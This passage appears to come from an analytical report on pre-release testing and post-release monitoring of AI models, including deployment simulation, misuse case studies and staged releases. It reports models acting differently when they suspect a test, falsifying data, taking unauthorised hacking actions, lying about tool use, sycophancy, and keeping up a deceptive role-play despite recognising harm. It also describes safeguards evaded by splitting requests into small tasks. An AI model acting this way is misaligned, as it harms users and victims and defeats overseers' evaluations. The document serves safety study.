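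Researchers can test whether awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening the internal signal for that awareness. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which this changed safety-relevant behaviour. But recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that an open model's ability to detect tests can be a poor guide to whether it behaves differently in them.

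Anthropic's figure of 43% for Mythos 5.2 is more worrying than a figure for recognition alone would be, because it covers cases where awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices differed from what the model would have done in real use. Readers therefore can't tell whether it behaved better or worse, or by how much.

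Apollo met the same difficulty when it tested GPT-6 Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo had only three days for all its testing and found high rates of test awareness, so it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

The UK AI Security Institute had the opposite problem: Astra behaved badly in its test, which simulated difficult hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. An explicit ban reduced this to 2 in 500. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour.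 If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the targets are fake, the result is much weaker evidence of danger. But in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do, so a model that is too quick to suspect a test could do real damage.

### Replaying real conversations

One way to make a test harder to recognise is to build it from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this with conversations from a model it has already released. The method, called deployment simulation, has five steps:

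1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations, removes identifying details and cuts each one off after a message from the user.
2. The candidate model, which OpenAI is considering for release, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Another AI model grades every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour, including any that the audit has just found. The share of bad replies becomes the forecast for real use, and can inform the decision to release.
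5. After release, OpenAI applies the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

The last step lets OpenAI find out how good its test was. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine concerned conduct, such as inventing facts or lying about tool use.

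The replayed conversations looked real to GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, when asked to classify conversations, the model labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of each group of conventional tests, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

In that comparison, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, whereas a new candidate has to continue conversations that an older model began. Li and colleagues found that how test-like a conversation appears depends partly on which model wrote it, and that regenerating up to the last nine messages did not remove this effect. They did not show that a candidate would notice the change of author, but their result is a reason to repeat the comparison with each new model.

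### How the forecasts compared with reality

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts, which uses real conversations chosen because they had led earlier models to misbehave. They first tested whether each method could predict if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

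This is a large difference, but it rests on 13 cases. The simulation was right in 12 of them and the difficult prompts in seven. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses involved extremist content, where the prompts had produced no failures from any model and so could not predict a change. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

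The simulation also estimates how often each misbehaviour will occur. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others, so even forecasts that only ranked them roughly correctly would produce a strong correlation.

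A tougher baseline is to assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rates as GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate than this baseline for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no more accurate on average. The table gives some of the simulation's best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
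|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. For a service that sends 100 million replies a day, the forecast would be 1,700 cases a day and the actual number 35,200. The behaviour is fairly harmless, but an equally large error about a dangerous behaviour could lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

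Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It beat the assumption of no change for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only three of the other nine. But an assumption of no change is bound to do badly on behaviours selected because they changed, and before release a developer can only use the forecasts to judge which rates will change. Eight of the 20 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of those eight the actual rate moved in the opposite direction to the forecast.

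The simulation is more reliable for comparing two models than for predicting an exact rate, because some of its errors affect both models equally. For harassment, it estimated rates of 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the actual rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Both estimates were much too low, but the estimated difference between the models was correctly small. A developer could therefore apply the simulated change to the old model's known rate instead of using the simulated rate.

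The forecasts in the table also had an advantage that forecasts made for a real release decision would not have. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before they looked at the real rates. The original forecasts did not significantly outperform either the difficult prompts or the assumption of no change. The later forecasts estimated rates better than the difficult prompts did, but the researchers corrected errors in the comparison after seeing the outcomes and do not treat that result as confirmed.

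There is also little evidence that the audit can find new misbehaviour. Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, was the only significant new misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT over the period. When they later ran their audit on a simulation of that release, they found the behaviour. But it was relatively common, so the result doesn't show how well the audit would find rarer misbehaviour.

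### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people talk to the new model about different things. Williams and colleagues separated these causes once they had real conversations with GPT-5.4. They had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations and compared them with its original replies. Any large difference had to come from the environment, since the model and the conversations were the same. To isolate the effect of the change in conversations, they then compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies in its own conversations with its simulated replies in GPT-5.2's conversations.

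The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies through different software from the live product, a problem they have since fixed. A developer can check for this before a release by simulating its current public model. But the two kinds of error sometimes cancelled out, so a better environment could make a few forecasts worse.

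Changes in the conversations mattered less between these releases, but they still had a noticeable effect. For many kinds of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week with a single model than between one model and the next. Updates to the model's standing instructions may have caused some of that weekly variation. Williams and colleagues think using only the most recent conversations would probably help.

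Realistic environments are hardest to build for models that act on a computer, because a single task can involve hundreds of commands whose results depend on files and websites that keep changing. An unreleased model working on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another AI model imitate those systems' responses. When that model had only basic information, a judge shown one real and one simulated record mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the imitating model also had the original record, a copy of the code, past responses from similar tools and read-only access to network services.

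OpenAI used this approach before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. It looked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's.

But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though awareness that Astra didn't state might. OpenAI puts more weight on the judge's results, and here the judge mistook Astra's simulated record for the real one 42.6% of the time, which is fairly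 close to guessing. Even so, a capable model can evidently still suspect that a task built from a real conversation is a test.

### What replayed conversations leave out

Deployment simulation mainly helps to estimate the everyday harm, h, in the earlier calculation of when a test is worth running, and is little help in estimating the permanent harm, K. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so a rare catastrophic misuse would probably not appear in them. OpenAI therefore presents the method as an addition to deliberate attacks and other targeted tests.

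The sample may also leave out the people who matter most for safety. For the ChatGPT forecasts, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and customers who connect their own software to the model. Someone planning an attack has an obvious reason to choose one of these options.

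A stronger model also attracts new uses. Astra was the first model OpenAI judged to have reached its Critical threshold for cyberattack. Old conversations probably contain few requests for work that earlier models couldn't do, because people had less reason to ask for it. The simulation also stops after one reply, so it can't capture how a user would adapt over a longer exchange, although preliminary experiments with several turns did not produce meaningfully better estimates.

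A developer releasing its first model has no earlier conversations to replay, and neither does a company that has only published open weights and never sees how people use them. Both could use someone else's conversations, as could outside evaluators, who rarely have access to a developer's private data.

Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants agreed to publication in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. Using the public data, they correctly identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

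Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Without that reasoning, the average error in the forecasts for misaligned conduct rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant. An evaluator could use these forecasts to spot a large increase in a common problem, but they are too rough to settle a close comparison between two models. They may also be less accurate for models from companies other than OpenAI, because WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's models and the researchers checked the forecasts only against ChatGPT.

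## Finding and correcting dangers after release

Even careful testing can't reveal everything people will do with a model, so the developer has to deal with any danger that emerges after release while people are using it. This takes five steps: something produces a signal, someone detects it, and the developer diagnoses the cause, corrects it and confirms that the correction worked. The earlier calculation treated all five steps as a single response time, T.

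### From a signal to a confirmed correction

A signal is any trace that a danger leaves, such as a user's complaint, an odd pattern in the developer's logs or a call from a hacked company. Detection means picking that trace out of ordinary use, which is hard even with an accurate filter. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, of which one in a million is dangerous, and its filter flags 99% of the dangerous ones and 0.1% of the rest. Each day it would flag 99 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, so about one flag in 1,000 would be correct. If one person can review 100 flags a day, the developer would need about 1,000 reviewers.

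Looking at whole accounts makes this much easier. With the same filter, an ordinary customer with 1,000 conversations would get about one flag, so a customer with 50 flags would stand out. Attackers can reduce this advantage by spreading their work over many accounts.

Diagnosis means finding out whether the problem lies in the model, its safeguards or a particular user, and how far the harm has spread. A user's intent can be especially hard to establish. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes two researchers who used Claude to study or redesign toxins. Such work can lead to painkillers as well as poisons, and Anthropic did not claim that the researchers meant harm.

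A developer that runs the model on its own servers can choose from several corrections. The speeds for bans, filters and retraining in this table are rough estimates, and the other two speeds come from the GPT-4o case below.

| Correction | Speed | Effect on users | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban accounts | Minutes, once the developer has identified them | None, unless the ban hits an innocent customer | Banned users can open new accounts |
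| Add or tighten a filter | Days or weeks | Some harmless requests fail or go to a weaker model | Attackers look for a way round it |
| Change the model's standing instructions | Hours | Other replies may change too | The tendency remains in the model |
| Retrain the model | Weeks or months | The danger continues until the new version is ready | Training may introduce new problems |
| Withdraw the model or restore an earlier version | About a day | Everyone loses the new model | Harm already done remains |

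Developers of open-weight models can do almost none of this for copies that people have already downloaded.

A developer can confirm a correction fairly easily when the problem is how the model talks, by comparing its replies before and after. It is harder to confirm that a ban has stopped misuse, because a banned attacker who disappears may have given up, moved to another company's model or returned under a new name. Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, which it accused of copying Claude's reasoning to train its own models. The operators quickly moved their traffic to a second group of accounts.

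### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it had also supported delusions and destructive ideas.

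| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Automated tests look good and users in a small trial like the update. Some expert testers say its behaviour feels slightly off. OpenAI decides to release it. |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the update to ChatGPT's users. |
| 26–27 April | Staff monitor early use and user feedback. By Sunday 27 April the problem is clear. |
| Late on 27 April | OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions, which reduces much of the harm. |
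| 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours. |
| 29 April | OpenAI publishes its first statement. |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes a detailed account of what went wrong. |

OpenAI made its first correction about three days after the release began and restored the old version within about five. That was a fast response, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in 100,000 of them was in a crisis that sycophantic replies could make worse, that would be 5,000 people.

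Before the release, OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the required pre-release tests measured it, and nobody had told the expert testers to look for it. Some of those testers still sensed that something was wrong. OpenAI trusted the good results from the tests and the trial over their impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The cause of the sycophancy helps explain why the trial misled OpenAI. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The trial also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, and a model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval. A larger trial might therefore only have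 made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

Release revealed the problem within three days, but this is weaker evidence for relying on monitoring than it seems. The small trial before release had already involved real users, and its results were misleading because of what OpenAI chose to measure. A developer that took its testers' doubts seriously could have caught the problem without exposing anyone else.

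OpenAI responded mainly by strengthening its checks before release. It promised to test for sycophancy, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good, and sometimes to run an early trial with volunteers. These checks can still miss related problems. For example, OpenAI's later simulation greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional dependence.

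### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Espionage is harder to spot than GPT-4o's flattery, which millions of users could see, because spies try to hide what they are doing. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and people mainly chose the targets and approved important steps.

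Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It published its report in November. Investigators confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of the targets and taken data. There was also evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams for continued spying. Banning the accounts stopped the attackers from using Claude through them, but it could not recover the data or remove intruders from the victims' networks.

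Anthropic gives no start date, so readers can't tell how long the campaign went unnoticed. Even a quick investigation might not have saved the first victims. In one example from the report, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort a database's contents, with at most 20 minutes of human attention. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes criminals who went from first access to bulk theft within hours at a business software company. A ten-day response can protect the next target, but it is too slow to help one that attackers have already entered.

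Tests had shown Anthropic that the cyber capabilities of AI models had doubled in six months, and the company expected them to keep growing. It was still surprised by how quickly attackers used those capabilities on a large scale. Testing what a model can do can't show whether a government's hackers are ready to hand most of an operation over to it.

Claude's mistakes accidentally provided some of the protection. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, including login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. A more reliable model would have saved them that effort. Anthropic argues that developers should still release such models because defenders need the same abilities. Its own investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence, which is a real benefit, but not one shared by the organisations that lost data in this campaign.

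### What the 2026 threat reports reveal

Anthropic's September report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes a new category, software for conventional weapons, with six cases from China, Russia and Yemen. One group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation software that worked without Claude.

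Anthropic already prohibited weapons development, so it had foreseen this kind of misuse in general terms. But conventional weapons are not among the four dangers that developers mainly test for. Alongside the September report, Anthropic developed new tests of how well models can help to build such weapons or locate people from fragments of information, and found that models were steadily improving. It also launched new filters for weapons and powerful explosives. In this case, use after release exposed a gap in the tests. Such gaps are probably common, because Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations do not systematically list how people might misuse their systems.

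Other cases were hard to predict because no single conversation looked harmful. An app studio in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on a network of over 20 dating apps, and told customers that everyone on the apps was real. In two weeks in April 2026, these characters talked to at least 25,000 people. Each exchange looked to Claude like ordinary role-play, because the false advertising and the charges for messages lay outside the conversation. In a few exchanges, including some with seriously ill or distressed users, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but kept playing the character. A tester who gave Claude one of these conversations would probably have found nothing wrong with the request.

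A model can also refuse most direct requests for harmful help and still give a lot of it over several requests. When an Iranian user sought help with malicious software, Claude refused nine out of ten openly harmful requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the user divided the work into small tasks across separate sessions. In another case, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest for a user linked to a Chinese police academy, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens to target. A score based only on first answers would have overstated how well these safeguards worked.

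Attackers are also handing more of the work to AI. Anthropic found that the approach of the 2025 espionage group had spread to criminals, political activists and people working alone. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) describes a shift to autonomous attacks. If attacks take less time and need fewer people, developers have to detect and correct misuse faster to limit harm as well as they did before.

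The reports cannot show how common misuse is, because they include only cases that a company detected and chose to publish. Anthropic selected its most notable and novel cases. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, it found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. That is encouraging, but Fable 5 was available for only about nine weeks of the nine months covered, and the company may have missed some misuse.

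### What monitoring cannot see

Developers can't always inspect what passes through their own servers. Some business customers use services with "zero data retention", meaning the provider does not keep their conversations. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons for this, but it also protects people who are hiding something.

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform used a zero-retention service, which hid the content of its traffic. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later changed the platform to send sensitive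 biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

Anthropic concluded that developers can offer the strongest biological capabilities safely only if they verify who their users are and keep at least some data, as Anthropic already does for its most capable models. But thieves can target stored conversations and governments can demand them, and users may stop confiding in a model if they know that its developer might read what they write. Developers can learn a lot from these conversations. According to the September report, some researchers told Claude secrets about state programmes. A company could use that knowledge to warn of a danger, but it would also hold a great deal of information about people who had done nothing wrong.

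A developer sees even less when people encrypt conversations so that only they can read them, or run a model on their own computers. Activity from a stolen account appears to come from a legitimate customer. One political activist attacked European parties and media for about a month using only stolen access to Claude. Blocking that access would also have cut off the customers it was stolen from, at least until they replaced their keys.

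Some harm happens where no AI company can observe it. A consultant used Claude to help build a system designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system runs on local computers with a different AI model. Anthropic's ban ended Claude's help with the design, but the system continued to operate.

Influence campaigns also take place mostly on other companies' websites. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an August 2026 investigation that began with AI-generated posts and uncovered a much larger operation built around a fake expert institute. In October, OpenAI reported on another Russian operation, which ran a front organisation in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly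 used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it. Investigators found the campaign through these reports, so a more careful group might have escaped detection.

### How often approved medicines turn out to have problems

Harm that appears late is difficult to study in frontier AI models because they are so new, but medicines have a much longer record. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the US regulator approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had at least one later safety event. For half of those 71 drugs, the first event came more than 4.2 years after approval.

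In 61 of the 123 events, the regulator added a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label. Another 59 were safety announcements, and only three were withdrawals. Most corrections therefore changed how doctors used a drug and left it on the market.

The size of drug trials explains much of this. MDedge, a medical news service, reports that most of the main trials behind approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If none of 1,000 patients has a particular reaction, the rule of three still can't rule out a rate of 3 in 1,000, which would mean 3,000 cases among a million patients. A six-month trial also can't find a reaction that takes two years to develop, however many patients it enrols.

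Rushing an approval may also make later safety problems more likely. Safety events were about 1.9 times as frequent for drugs that the regulator approved close to its deadline, and 2.2 times as frequent for those with accelerated approval, which relies on earlier or less direct evidence of benefit. But drugs with reviews shorter than 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the others, perhaps because the evidence for them was unusually clear. These are only associations, but they suggest that AI developers should worry more about pressure to meet a launch date than about the length of a review alone.

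A newer study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs, or 69%, after a median of 2.2 years. This rate is much higher than the one Downing and colleagues found, but it includes ordinary warnings, which they left out. The three kinds of event they counted affected at most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23%.

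The record of medicines strongly supports monitoring after release, because many risks go undiscovered even when a regulator requires human trials. But the 32% figure depends on how regulators test drugs, how people take them and what counts as a safety event, so it is not an estimate of how many AI models will turn out to be dangerous.

The time scale is also very different. If Claude Fable 5 had its first safety event after 4.2 years, that would be in August 2030. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five months after Fable 5, so most people will probably have switched to a newer model long before then. Attackers also deliberately search for new ways to make a model harmful, which patients don't do with a medicine. A cyberattack or an engineered epidemic would harm people who had never used the model, whereas a drug's side effects mostly harm the people who take it.

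Medicines also have a reporting system that AI lacks. Staff at the FDA, the US drug regulator, review new reports of individual cases every week, and a doctor usually knows which drug a patient took. The victim of a cyberattack often can't tell whether the attacker used an AI model, or which one. However, AI developers can change or withdraw every copy of a model on their own servers in about a day, which is a large advantage.

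### When release produces safety knowledge

OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for releasing a series of gradually more capable models and learning from how people use each one. The idea is that no company can predict everything people will try, so it is better to find problems early, while models are weak and mistakes are small. Society also gets time to adapt.

Several of the cases above support this. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy after the GPT-4o update, and Anthropic developed tests for conventional weapons work after people used Claude for it. But for the severe risks it already knows about, OpenAI relies on extensive testing before launch. It uses evidence from real use mainly to find "more subtle or emerging issues" such as changes in tone.

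The argument holds only if early errors are small enough for society to survive and correct. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a dangerous model did harm of 20 if people could correct all of it and 220 if some was permanent. Suppose the lesson from such an error prevents harm of 50 from later models. That is more than the harm from the correctable error, but much less than the harm from the error with permanent effects. If an error is so large that society can't recover, there may be no later models to apply the lesson to.

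GPT-4o's sycophancy met this condition for society as a whole, though perhaps not for every person who followed its advice. The espionage campaign also met it, although the victims can't make their data secret again. An epidemic started with a model's help would teach developers a great deal about their safeguards, but that lesson couldn't justify the release.

An error that society can survive today may be much worse with a more capable model. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) discusses an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. The attack hurt no one and did little economic damage. Amodei thinks a more capable group with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe, and worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could be capable of taking over the entire internet and doing hundreds of billions of dollars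 of damage. If this is right, a long record of small errors is weak evidence that the next one will also be small.

Correcting dangers after release depends heavily on whether small errors come before serious ones. When capabilities improve gradually, a weaker model will often fail in a similar but less harmful way before a stronger one does, which warns the developer. A sudden jump in capability could remove that warning. An attacker could also remove it by finding a serious weakness and keeping it secret until a more powerful model appears.

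Developers can learn some of the same lessons without a release. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or autonomous action, whereas current models provide plenty of useful evidence. This research requires a capable model, but developers can study many of its tendencies inside the company. They depend much more on outside use to learn what inventive people will do with it, as the dating apps and the rocket software illustrate.

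Finally, lessons about misuse have to reach people in time to be useful. Anthropic passed some findings directly to other developers and to governments, but the public did not learn until September 2026 about misuse from as early as December 2025. Between those dates, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and other models. If a new model comes out every couple of months and a public account of misuse takes up to nine months, outsiders may learn about a model's dangers after most customers have moved to a newer one.

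## Releasing in stages, and releases that cannot be undone

In a staged release, a developer opens a model to one group of users at a time and decides at each stage whether to continue. The developer can then learn from real use without exposing everyone at once. The first users are usually people it knows, such as partners under contract or security researchers whose identities it has checked.

### How a stage begins and ends

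During a limited stage, the developer watches how the model behaves and whether its safeguards block the right requests. The first users may also be able to use the model to repair their own systems before attackers have anything similar. This head start helps only with weaknesses that people can fix in advance. A company can fix a software flaw in days or weeks, but nobody can make a population immune to a virus that doesn't exist yet.

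Before opening the next stage, the developer needs evidence that this is safe, such as filters that withstand attack or repairs to the most serious known flaws. A low rate of misuse is less useful evidence than it seems, because fifty carefully chosen companies will probably misuse a model very little, but criminals would misuse it more.

A developer reverses a stage by withdrawing access from the newest group, which is harder with a large public than with a few partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut everyone off in June because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. The company then restored access in stages, starting with some US organisations after the government gave its approval on 26 June.

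OpenAI tried an early form of staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published the smallest of four versions in February, larger ones in May and August, and the largest in November, while outside researchers studied possible misuse and ways to detect machine-written text. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Because it published the weights at each stage, it could not withdraw a version after release and could only delay the next one. In August, two graduate students published their own copy of the largest version, so OpenAI's last three months of delay achieved little.

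### Why Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, after six weeks of internal use, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes some of the flaws the model had found. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. It found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

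Outsiders got similar results. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Successes like these prove that the model has the capability, whether or not it identifies the task as a test.

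Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company to hold the model back. In the system card, Anthropic said the decision did not stem from that policy and judged that catastrophic risk from biological and chemical weapons, misaligned behaviour and automated research remained low. A less cautious company with the same policy could therefore have released the model.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained or lost access |
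|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations gain Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends the programme to about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | The public gains Fable 5 with filters, and Glasswing partners gain Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity filters |
| 12 June | Everyone loses both models |
| 26 June – 1 July | Some US organisations regain Mythos 5, then the public regains Fable 5 |
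| 6 October | Anthropic opens three levels of access to security teams that apply |

The public therefore waited nine weeks for a model of similar ability. Anthropic had planned to try its new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model, so the safeguards would also be released in stages. In the month before Fable 5 launched, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards.

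It is less clear why Anthropic moved to the next stage when it did. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that the company had not yet developed the safeguards needed for general release and knew of no other developer that had. Fable 5 launched seven days later. The safeguards may have been almost ready, and outside testers had attacked them at length. But the announcement did not specify what test result would be good enough, so outsiders could not check whether the safeguards had met a standard set in advance.

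There was no agreed standard for reversing the release either. The government acted after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

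Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate how much a jailbreak lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find it. If governments and developers agreed on such a scale, a model could stay available while its developer fixed a minor jailbreak, and be withdrawn only for the worst ones.

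### What defenders did with the time

Within about a month, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), by October Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from Glasswing for the period between April and July. Anthropic considers this an undercount because the figure comes from a survey of only some partners.

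The number of flaws repaired matters more than the number found, but Anthropic didn't report how many its partners repaired. Partners probably repair flaws fairly quickly, because they control their own code. Business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own software in three weeks. This also means defenders could do a good deal of useful work without Mythos Preview.

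Open-source software is easier to follow. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models have found there, which gave these figures for 2 November:

| Step | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

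Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Even if all 629 patches came after the April launch, maintainers averaged only about 21 a week, and at that pace they would need about four years to patch the other 4,458 flaws. The true number of patches may be higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design patches.

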